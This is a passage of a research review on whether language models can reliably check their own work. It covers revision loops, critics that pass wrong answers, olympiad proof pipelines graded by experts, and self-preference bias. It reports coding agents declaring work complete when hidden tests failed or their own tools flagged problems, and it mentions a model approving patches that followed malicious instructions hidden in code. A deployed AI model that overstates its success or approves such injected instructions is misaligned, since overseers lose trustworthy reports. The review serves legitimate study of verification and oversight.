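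Luo and colleagues then tried to train three smaller models to check their work better. The smaller model works until it has a candidate solution, then a stronger model takes over to test and repair it. The smaller model is trained only on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised success on TerminalBench 2.1 by 10 to 17 points. Training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it by only 1 to 9 points and cut scores on a different set of coding tasks by 6 to 26 points, probably because a model that studies only a better model's candidates rarely sees the mistakes it will have to catch in its own. On average, first candidates improved by 5.5 points and the net gain from later work rose by 7.2, so learning to check seems to have improved first attempts too.

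### Medical images: most wrong answers pass

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six small open models that answer questions about medical images, where an agent can't check its answer by running a test. Each model answered the questions in five datasets, then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation that included the image. Another language model compared the answers with the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its judgments on 98 of 100 samples.

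The six models passed 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for the best model to 92% for the worst. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4's errors in graph colouring did not show this strong tendency towards approval.

Judging by their average scores, the models accepted correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, at about 81% against 71%. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, a model finding no errors in it would raise that to about 53%.

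Jin and colleagues also showed each model the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. Models also favoured their own correct answers, but on average the preference was about 7 points stronger for wrong ones. A false acceptance rate measured on another model's mistakes will therefore tend to underestimate the rate in a loop where the model checks its own work.

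In a loop of up to five turns, the model received each verdict with its explanation and answered again. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When the first answer was wrong, the model passed a wrong answer at least once within the five turns 88% of the time. A loop that stopped the first time the model found no errors would have returned a wrong answer in most of those cases.

Jin and colleagues cut false acceptances to about 40% by changing the check. They had the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. If the answers differed, the model named a visual detail that would tell them apart, then looked for that detail in a new call without seeing either answer. A final call matched the observation to one of the two answers. The new check took roughly nine model calls per answer and increased false rejections, which rose from 15% to 31% on one dataset. It kept the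 loop from lowering accuracy but produced no real gain, with accuracy after five turns at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began.

These rates probably don't carry over to other images. Jin and colleagues also tested five of the models on general pictures, where false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower than on medical images. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

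### Self-verification as a stopping signal for locating objects

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tested the decision to stop revising. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around an object from a description such as "a zebra looking left". The model then saw its box on the image and could revise it twice. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one closely enough.

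Without training on examples of correction, the model went from 79.6% correct on its first box to 17.0% on its last. That training prevented most of the drop. But the trained loop did not beat a single attempt when Tripathy and Krishnan rescored its runs with rules that a real system could follow. An earlier version of the paper had reported a gain from the same runs, 82.0% to 79.6%, by using the best of the three boxes for each image, which requires knowing the true location.

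One set of rules used the probability the model gave to "yes" when shown each box and asked whether it was correct. The percentages below are for two trained versions of the model on 505 images. Both learned from worked examples of correction, and one was then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate final boxes.

| How the loop chooses a box | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning too |
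|---|---|---|
| Keep the first box, never revise | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Stop when "yes" reaches 50% | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| Stop when "yes" reaches 90% | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| Keep the box with the highest "yes" | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Choose the best box using the true location | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Every rule based on the model's verdict did worse than not revising at all. The model's confidence correlated only weakly with the accuracy of its boxes, at about 0.22. The model was also underconfident, giving "yes" an average probability of about 40% although most of its boxes were correct. Stricter thresholds therefore did more harm, because they sent more good boxes back for revision.

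A better verdict would have helped little here, since even perfect choices gained only 2.4 points. The model also made poor use of outside help, as its next box barely improved when Tripathy and Krishnan drew the true box on the image instead of the model's own. They tested one small model with one question wording, so a larger model or a separately trained judge could do better.

### The strongest models of late 2026

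Tests of newer models mostly concern coding agents, and they measure what the agent reports when it finishes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) follows agents, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, as they build on their own code over many steps. In a sample of 2,157 final reports, agents declared the work complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of the steps that had failed and 73% of those that had passed. If half of all steps pass, a step with such a report has only about a 58% chance of having passed.

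A rate of 52% is close to GPT-5.5's in the terminal study, but it was measured later, when the agent writes its final report. By then, the agent has usually fixed the faults it found. The remaining failures are those its checks missed, those it could not repair, and those its checks led it to accept. In one run on a web-page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every test it could see but sized some elements wrongly. Two of the visible tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In another Fable 5.1 run, the agent's own checking tool flagged 11 problems, and the agent judged them acceptable.

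*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, compares self-tests with hidden tests. Where runs of the same task stage ended with different self-test results, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time if the self-test had passed and 47.9% if it had failed. Comparing runs of the same stage removes most differences in difficulty, so this is fairly strong evidence that self-test results were a poor guide to whether the features worked. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed.

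A self-test can miss an error because it contains the same error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts at engineering simulations. In 28.5% of them, the agent's program shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption with the calculation meant to verify it.

These rates depend on what counts as a claim of success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses fixed rules to find requests where a coding agent's last test run passed and its closing message claimed success. Under these rules, 61.3% of requests met both conditions, compared with 56.3% under an independent version of the same rules. Some models write little closing text, so a low rate of claimed success may not mean they are more cautious. Differences of a few percentage points between models in such studies don't mean much.

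Critics don't always lean towards approval. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports that one language-model verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model, trained to score answers, passed only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that check other agents' work. All 19 models it tests, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, and the best rate of accepting valid work was only about 70%. Writing a program to check another agent's solution is a different task from judging one's own, so this doesn't contradict the coding results, but it does mean that a newer model won't necessarily be a lenient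 critic.

The most favourable result comes from *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), which tests models on 108 tax cases that contain a contradiction. While solving the cases, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of them. When asked in a separate step to look for contradictions, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the cases, and the combined system wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of sound cases. Checking whether several answers from the same model agreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. So a separate check can reveal problems that a model misses while working. But the contradictions were in the questions, so finding them didn't require a model to find an error in an argument it had just written.

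## What did experts find in proofs that models had passed themselves?

When a model finds no errors in its own mathematical proof, experts can test that verdict by grading the proof. Results differ widely between studies. In one, experts accepted all 17 proofs that a revision loop had passed. In another, they gave 28 such proofs about a quarter of the available marks.

### The Huang and Yang pipeline

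Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop that accepts a proof only after five clean verdicts. One model does all the work:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching the final answer.
2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews its draft and improves it. This step mainly buys more thinking time, since Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its reasoning allowance on the first draft.
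3. **Bug report.** The model, now instructed as an examiner, checks every step and lists the faults without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete.
4. **Review of the report.** The model rereads each complaint and deletes the mistaken ones. This step is optional.
5. **Correction.** The model revises the proof using the report, and the loop goes back to step 3.
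6. **Decision.** The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world contest for school students, sets six problems that need full proofs. The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Without the pipeline, the models scored between 21% and 38% when MathArena, an independent testing project, had each of them write 32 solutions per problem and choose its own best.

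MathArena, which did not build the pipeline, also ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. This is strong evidence that the loop can help a lot.

Huang and Yang believed that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They based this on long experience with the verifier and had no measurements of its reliability.

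### Expert marks in IMO-Bench

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the same pipeline on 60 proof problems and had experts mark each proof out of seven, as at the IMO. The problems come from IMO-Bench, a set of tests that Google DeepMind built while preparing its own olympiad system. An almost correct proof with minor errors was worth six points, and a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results was worth one, though the experts could give any whole number.

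The table shows the percentage of available points that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned. The last three rows break down the advanced set.

| Problems | Model alone | Model in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set (30) | 55.2 | 69.5 |
| Advanced set (30) | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| New problems (18) | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| Altered problems from the 2024 IMO (6) | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Problems from the 2025 US olympiad (6) | 33.3 | 52.4 |

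For 28 of the 30 advanced problems, the pipeline returned a proof with five clean verdicts. Anyone who trusted those verdicts would have expected the pipeline to score over 90%.

The pipeline earned 52 of the advanced set's 210 points, or 24.8%. This score limits how many proofs could have been correct, though it isn't the percentage that were, because a flawed proof can earn some points. A proof that is correct or has only minor errors earns at least six points, so nine such proofs would have earned at least 54. At most eight of the 28 passed proofs therefore met that standard, and at least 20 did worse.

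The pipeline scored 15 points more than the model alone, and 13 of those points came from the 12 problems based on past competitions. On the 18 new problems, it added only two points out of a possible 126. Luong and colleagues suggest that some of the systems they tested may have overfitted to familiar problems.

Running the pipeline many times also weakened its five-verdict rule. A single run could go through up to 30 rounds of checking and fixing, and it ended without a proof after ten failed checks in a row. But Luong and colleagues started up to 100 runs per problem and needed only one of them to return a proof. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and each run has a 2% chance of returning a flawed proof that gets five clean verdicts. The chance that at least one of 100 independent runs returns such a proof is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the user would see its five clean verdicts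 but none of the failed runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also fairly poor at grading proofs. Another part of IMO-Bench contains 1,000 proofs that experts had graded, split about equally between correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. Given only the problem and the proof, the model chose the right category 44% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Huang and Yang used a different prompt, so their verifier may have done better.

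Some of the errors that got past Gemini were elementary. In one proof, the writer showed that a quantity A was at least as large as both B and C, then concluded that B was at least as large as C. Luong and colleagues report that their automatic grader, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, often missed errors like this even though it had a correct solution for comparison.

### The 2026 olympiad

A later system had the same trouble with the hardest problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that its system, built on Nemotron models, officially entered the 2026 IMO and submitted six proofs that had all passed its final panel of model verifiers. The official graders gave full marks to four proofs and one point out of seven to each of the other two. The total was 30 points, one more than a gold medal required.

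The two failures were on Problems 3 and 6, the positions that Luong and colleagues class as the hardest at an IMO. A separate jury of models also gave those two proofs credit that the official graders did not. The system kept searching after the cutoff and found another proof of Problem 6, which a human gave four points out of seven in an unofficial regrade. So the proof it submitted for that problem was probably not the best it could have written.

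### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of the many unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia the 700 problems that the database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 responses, and a team of mathematicians sorted them.

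| Experts' judgment | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |
| Total passed by the verifier | 212 |

Of the 200 responses that the mathematicians could mark, 68.5% were wrong and only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question. Four of these contained apparently new solutions, and the other nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas and did the initial screening quickly, so they may have misjudged some responses.

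These figures don't give the verifier's false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many wrong drafts it rejected. The verifier was still useful as a filter, because the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems and it cut the number left to read by more than two thirds. The results would have been much worse for someone who had planned to use the passed proofs without reading them.

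The 50 correct answers to unintended questions are a different kind of failure. Some of the problem statements had mistakes or omissions, including a few made by Erdős himself, and Aletheia did not have the website's definitions. A critic can check every step of such a proof correctly and still approve an answer to the wrong question, and a formal proof checker would approve it too. In their general paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues add that when a question is ambiguous, the agent tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that it was not the intended one.

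Experts don't always agree about what counts as a proof. Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051 justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four of the five mathematicians who marked it found this acceptable and one did not, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Some apparent false acceptances therefore reflect differences in how much detail readers expect.

### First Proof

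First Proof is a project that tests AI on questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia on the project's first ten problems in February 2026. Both versions returned proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of version A's six proofs correct, and five of version B's.

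The paper's main result, that Aletheia solved six problems, counts the better of its two versions' proofs for each problem. The team chose between them using its own mathematical judgment. Someone running only one version would have received one or two bad proofs out of six.

One of the bad proofs, version A's solution to Problem 7, had been through an additional review. Gemini 3 Deep Think checked it, reported that it was fixable and revised it. Experts still found a critical flaw in the revised proof. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without establishing a finiteness condition that the rule requires.

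*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar weakness in 39 solutions from four systems, refereed by about 30 experts. The solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed results, and citation failures were common even though several of the systems tried to check their references. This is less direct evidence about proofs that models had passed themselves, because the rules required a solution to every problem. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

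### QED, where experts accepted every passed proof

The best result comes from *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested an open-source system of the same name on 18 research projects. Experts had proposed the projects and knew of no complete solution to any of them. In the runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the verifier examined 214 candidate proofs and passed 17. The experts accepted all 17.

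QED's checking differs from a general request to find errors in several ways. The verifier sees the problem and the finished proof but none of the writer's reasoning. It begins with the structure of the proof:

- It compares the problem word by word with the statement that the proof actually establishes, and any discrepancy is an automatic failure.
- It looks up every citation and checks that the source contains the exact result and that the result's conditions hold.
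- It checks that the smaller claims in the proof add up to the main one.

Only a proof that passes these checks gets a line-by-line review. The writer must also mark the proof's hardest original steps and give them in full detail, and the verifier looks for difficult steps left unmarked. These rules address the main faults experts found in the Erdős and First Proof solutions.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample. Even if they were independent, a system whose passed proofs were wrong 16% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 17 right. They probably weren't independent, since 12 of the 16 runs that the paper lists for QED's successful projects came from a single project on fluid equations.

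If nearly all of the 197 rejected candidates were wrong, a verifier that accepted 5% of flawed proofs would have passed about ten of them. QED passed none, so its false acceptance rate was probably low, at least for these candidates. Some may have been easy to reject, since the models often left the hardest part as a sketch.

An and colleagues report that an early version, which used the same model to write and verify proofs in separate calls, passed bad proofs more often. They blame the model's bias towards its own reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 214 candidates in the later test without a high false acceptance rate.

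### Why the results differ

| Loop and problems | Attempted | Passed | Experts' judgment of the passed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, advanced IMO-Bench set | 30 problems | 29 | 96% of the points |
| Huang and Yang pipeline, advanced IMO-Bench set | 30 problems | 28 | 27% of the points |
| Nemotron system, 2026 IMO | 6 problems | 6 | Four with full marks, two with one point |
| Aletheia, First Proof, two versions | 10 problems each | 12 | 9 correct |
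| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 problems | 212 | 63 correct out of 200 marked, 13 as intended |
| QED with GPT-5.5 | 214 candidates | 17 | All 17 accepted |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because both loops worked on the same problems. They returned almost the same number of proofs, but the proofs differed greatly in quality. The most obvious reason is that Aletheia used a much stronger model, from January 2026, which could solve most of the problems. Google had used this benchmark while developing its systems, so the 96% may be somewhat inflated, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 70 points.

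The same agent did worse as the problems got harder. Feng and colleagues report that, of the problems it answered, Aletheia got 96% right at olympiad level, over 82% on PhD-level exercises and 31.5% on the Erdős problems. As in the earlier hard-task example, we would expect some drop in accuracy even if the critic stayed equally good. The Erdős study also used an older and substantially weaker model, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the decline.

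QED shows that a finding of no errors can be reliable even when most drafts fail, if the critic is strict enough. It found complete solutions to only five of the 18 projects. The Huang and Yang pipeline, by contrast, returned a proof for nearly every advanced problem, including many that its model evidently could not solve. Users have reason to be suspicious of a loop that almost always returns a proof for hard problems.

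It's unclear how much of QED's success came from its special checks and how much from GPT-5.5 being a better critic than the models of 2025. An and colleagues tested the system on two probability problems with individual parts removed. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes, and without the rule about marking hard steps, the writer left the harder half of the argument as a sketch. But they didn't measure how often the verifier passed wrong proofs without each part, because each additional proof would have taken hours of an expert's time.

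## Why does a model miss its own errors?

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might catch its own mistakes because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. They were answering a doubt they had raised about self-criticism, that a model that understood the flaws in its work could perhaps have avoided them.

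Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained each model both to summarise passages and to criticise summaries, so the critic had the same knowledge as the writer. Under 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that human labellers could find, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. The remaining flaws in the stronger models' summaries were also harder to criticise, but the larger models still gave more useful criticism of their own summaries because their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of the task. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general, and they didn't know whether it would continue under reinforcement learning.

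A model can fail to state a flaw it has partly detected. In one study, a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary had flaws was a better guide to quality than the criticisms it wrote, and this gap didn't shrink as models grew. On addition and reading comprehension, the written criticisms did better. So a critic that lists no errors may still have some evidence that the draft is bad.

Later researchers have offered four main explanations for missed errors, which call for different tests.

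| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The critic lacks the knowledge to see the error | It misses the error whoever wrote the text and wherever the text appears |
| The critic favours its own text | In a fresh conversation, it passes its own wrong answers more often than comparable ones from other models |
| The earlier answer in the conversation biases the critic | It catches the error when the same text appears in a fresh conversation |
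| Stronger writers make subtler errors | Other critics miss the error too |

All four explanations can be true at once, and they suggest different remedies. Starting a new conversation, for example, can remove the bias from an earlier answer but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### The critic lacks the same knowledge as the writer

Some tasks, such as Sudoku, have a shortcut for checking answers, but a model generally has to know chemistry to check a claim about it. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions about science, social science and common sense. When models checked their own answers, though, the gain was small on every kind of task.

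Even in mathematics, critics often don't use quicker ways to check a solution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to verify a solution tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When verifiers wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. The same habit could lead a critic to accept a wrong draft, because the two answers match if the critic repeats the writer's mistake.

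The results in *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to show that models are especially bad at noticing their own errors. The researchers asked models to criticise and correct their own answers, then a fixed set of answers from other models, about half of which were wrong. Most models changed fewer than 5% of their own answers from wrong to right, but on two of the easier benchmarks they corrected 30% to 45% of the other models' answers.

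But those percentages count all answers, including the ones that were already right. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems alone, so only about five per hundred of its own answers needed fixing, compared with fifty per hundred in the other models' set. Most of those fifty were probably on problems that GPT-4o could solve. On college mathematics, where GPT-4o solved only 41.6% alone, its corrections left the other models' set at about 50% correct, where it started. Missing knowledge explains this pattern at least as well as a bias towards the model's own work does.

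### The critic favours its own text

Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality, and counts only the excess as bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, shows why a model's ranking of its own answer should be compared with the rankings of outside judges. Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but this doesn't show bias by itself, because the outside judges also ranked Opus first. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers in the panel and rarely ranked them at the top, yet each placed its own answer higher than the outside judges did. By this measure, all the judges showed some self-preference,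 to varying degrees.

Early studies probably overestimated models' preference for their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and added a control group of matched answers. A judge that can't identify the better of two answers will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, and this uncertainty can look like bias. Such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect against the new baseline, although some evidence of bias remained.

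In most of these studies, a judge ranks or scores rival answers, but the critic in a revision loop usually sees one draft and has to say whether it is wrong. The medical-image study by Jin and colleagues is closer to that situation. It found that models in fresh conversations favoured their own wrong answers, which is decent evidence of a real effect, at least in small models.

A model may miss its own errors more because the text is familiar than because the text is its own. Lu and colleagues compared solutions written by different models and found that a verifier accepted more of a writer's wrong answers when the writer's solutions were more similar to the verifier's. However, models that write alike may also make the same mistakes, so this correlation could reflect either a preference for familiar text or a shared lack of knowledge.

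### The earlier answer in the conversation biases the critic

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model treats an error differently depending on whose turn contains it.

The experiment tested the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, it appeared in the user's message with the question, and the model wrote a reply. In the other, it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. A correction counted only if the model reached the right final answer.

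Tsui used three sets of errors. The first had 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted reasoning mistakes into 1,313 solutions to grade-school problems. The third had 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems, containing real mistakes made by language models. The table shows the average percentage corrected by 14 open models not specially trained in long reasoning.

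| Planted errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the gap between the two positions the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

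For grade-school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Across models and datasets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models made nearly two thirds fewer corrections when an error was moved from the user's message to their own reply. This figure is not the share of errors they left uncorrected in their own output.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start looking for them without a prompt like these.

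Tsui attributes missed errors mainly to training data. Ordinary instruction data consists largely of polished answers, and the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections of reasoning transcripts, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning transcripts cut its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% weren't about mathematics. Models trained for long reasoning had little or no blind spot.

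Evidence from inside the models also suggests that where an error appears affects whether the model corrects it. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when the error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the user-message state raised its correction rate on grade-school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect.

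The experiment differs from a revision loop because nobody asked the models to check anything. In a revision loop, the critic is explicitly asked to find errors, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait".

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to do tasks such as rating a code patch for correctness. The model rated the patch in the same reply where it wrote the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

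GPT-5 was better at telling which of its own patches passed the official tests when it rated them in a fresh conversation. The AUROC of its ratings was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 in the same reply. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, which makes a revision loop more likely to stop on a bad patch. In another setting from the same study, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

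Telling the model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The conversation format also didn't matter when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, with an AUROC of 0.99 in every format. The bias seems to occur only when the model rates its own text and the conversation presents that text as the model's earlier work. Khullar and colleagues also found that more reasoning didn't consistently help, so the small blind spot in Tsui's reasoning models doesn't mean newer models are free of this problem.

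### Stronger writers make subtler errors

Even an unbiased, well-informed critic can miss an error because the writer is good. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They used 15 models, each as both writer and verifier, which gave 225 pairings.

Each writer produced 64 answers per problem, and verifiers received up to eight of them, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. A strong writer fails mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of rejection rates would mix the writer's skill with the difficulty of the problem. To reduce this effect, the comparison included only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once.

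Errors in solutions written by stronger models were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern.

A model may miss an error when the rest of its solution is consistent with it. In the wrong solutions, weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other errors visible on the surface. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so each later step looked sound. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer as the models that wrote them got stronger.

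Other things may have contributed to the 83%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share errors. Mistakes in the answer key would also affect strong writers more, because a larger share of their answers marked wrong would actually be right. But neither seems likely to explain a pattern that appears across many verifiers and three kinds of task.

Verifiers were worse at recognising correct solutions when problems were harder, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. On a hard task, a critic may therefore reject more good drafts without getting better at catching bad ones.

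Stronger models could in principle make up for their subtler errors by becoming better critics, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries. But when Lu and colleagues examined verdicts on reasoning problems, more accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and reasoning training raised this share in both Qwen families they examined. To test their idea that strong models already check their work as they write, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

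### How much does a fresh context remove?

In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, using a fresh conversation removed nearly all of the measured bias. But the patches in that experiment were probably easy to judge, because an AUROC of 0.99 is far higher than most critics have reached elsewhere. On harder material, we should expect a model to miss many more errors even in a fresh conversation.

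In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit from reviewing work in a new session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a new one. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage, but that result came from the first of three runs. Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

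Several of the critics with high false acceptance rates were already working in fresh contexts. The medical-image models, for example, accepted 71% of their wrong answers in a fresh context, and even a more resource-intensive check that hid the first answer left more than half of those false acceptances.

Tsui also gave three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message. They reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The 14 models had corrected 62% to 91% of planted errors in the same position.

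A model can often solve the problem in which an error is planted, whereas a natural error shows that the model has already failed at least once. The 89.3% improvement from "Wait" applies to a gap measured on planted errors, so we shouldn't expect one word to remove 89% of the errors missed in a real loop. However, the models may have noticed more of their natural errors than they corrected, and larger models might do better.

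Starting a fresh context takes little effort, so a revision loop should normally use one to check the work. I think the evidence shows that this removes a real bias but leaves most of the difficult errors, either because the critic lacks the knowledge to find them or because they look convincing to almost any critic. Using a different model as the critic might help with errors of the first kind, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

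### Would a different model help?

Suppose two critics review the same 100 wrong drafts, and each passes 20. If the critics err independently, a loop that requires approval from both lets through about 4 wrong drafts (20% of 20) instead of 20. If both pass the same 12 drafts, the second critic catches only 8 of the first critic's 20 misses.

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between errors. For two critics with the same error rate *e*, it is

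(share of drafts on which both err − *e*²) / [*e*(1 − *e*)]

The correlation here is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, where zero means the critics err independently and one means they miss exactly the same drafts. At 0.5, the second critic still removes 40% of the false acceptances, but it would remove 80% if the critics erred independently.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system takes the majority output. The method assumes that the programs will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program written at two universities from one specification. Over a million tests, the individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test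 far more often than independence predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded to what they called inaccurate statements about their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their result shows that people working separately can make coincident mistakes without copying one another. There is even less reason to expect language models to fail independently, since their training data overlaps heavily.

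*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A second model that checks a draft by solving the problem itself may therefore reach the same wrong answer, in which case it will probably approve the draft.

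*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Its measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and uses the probabilities that models give to each answer. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models.

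Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation:

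*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

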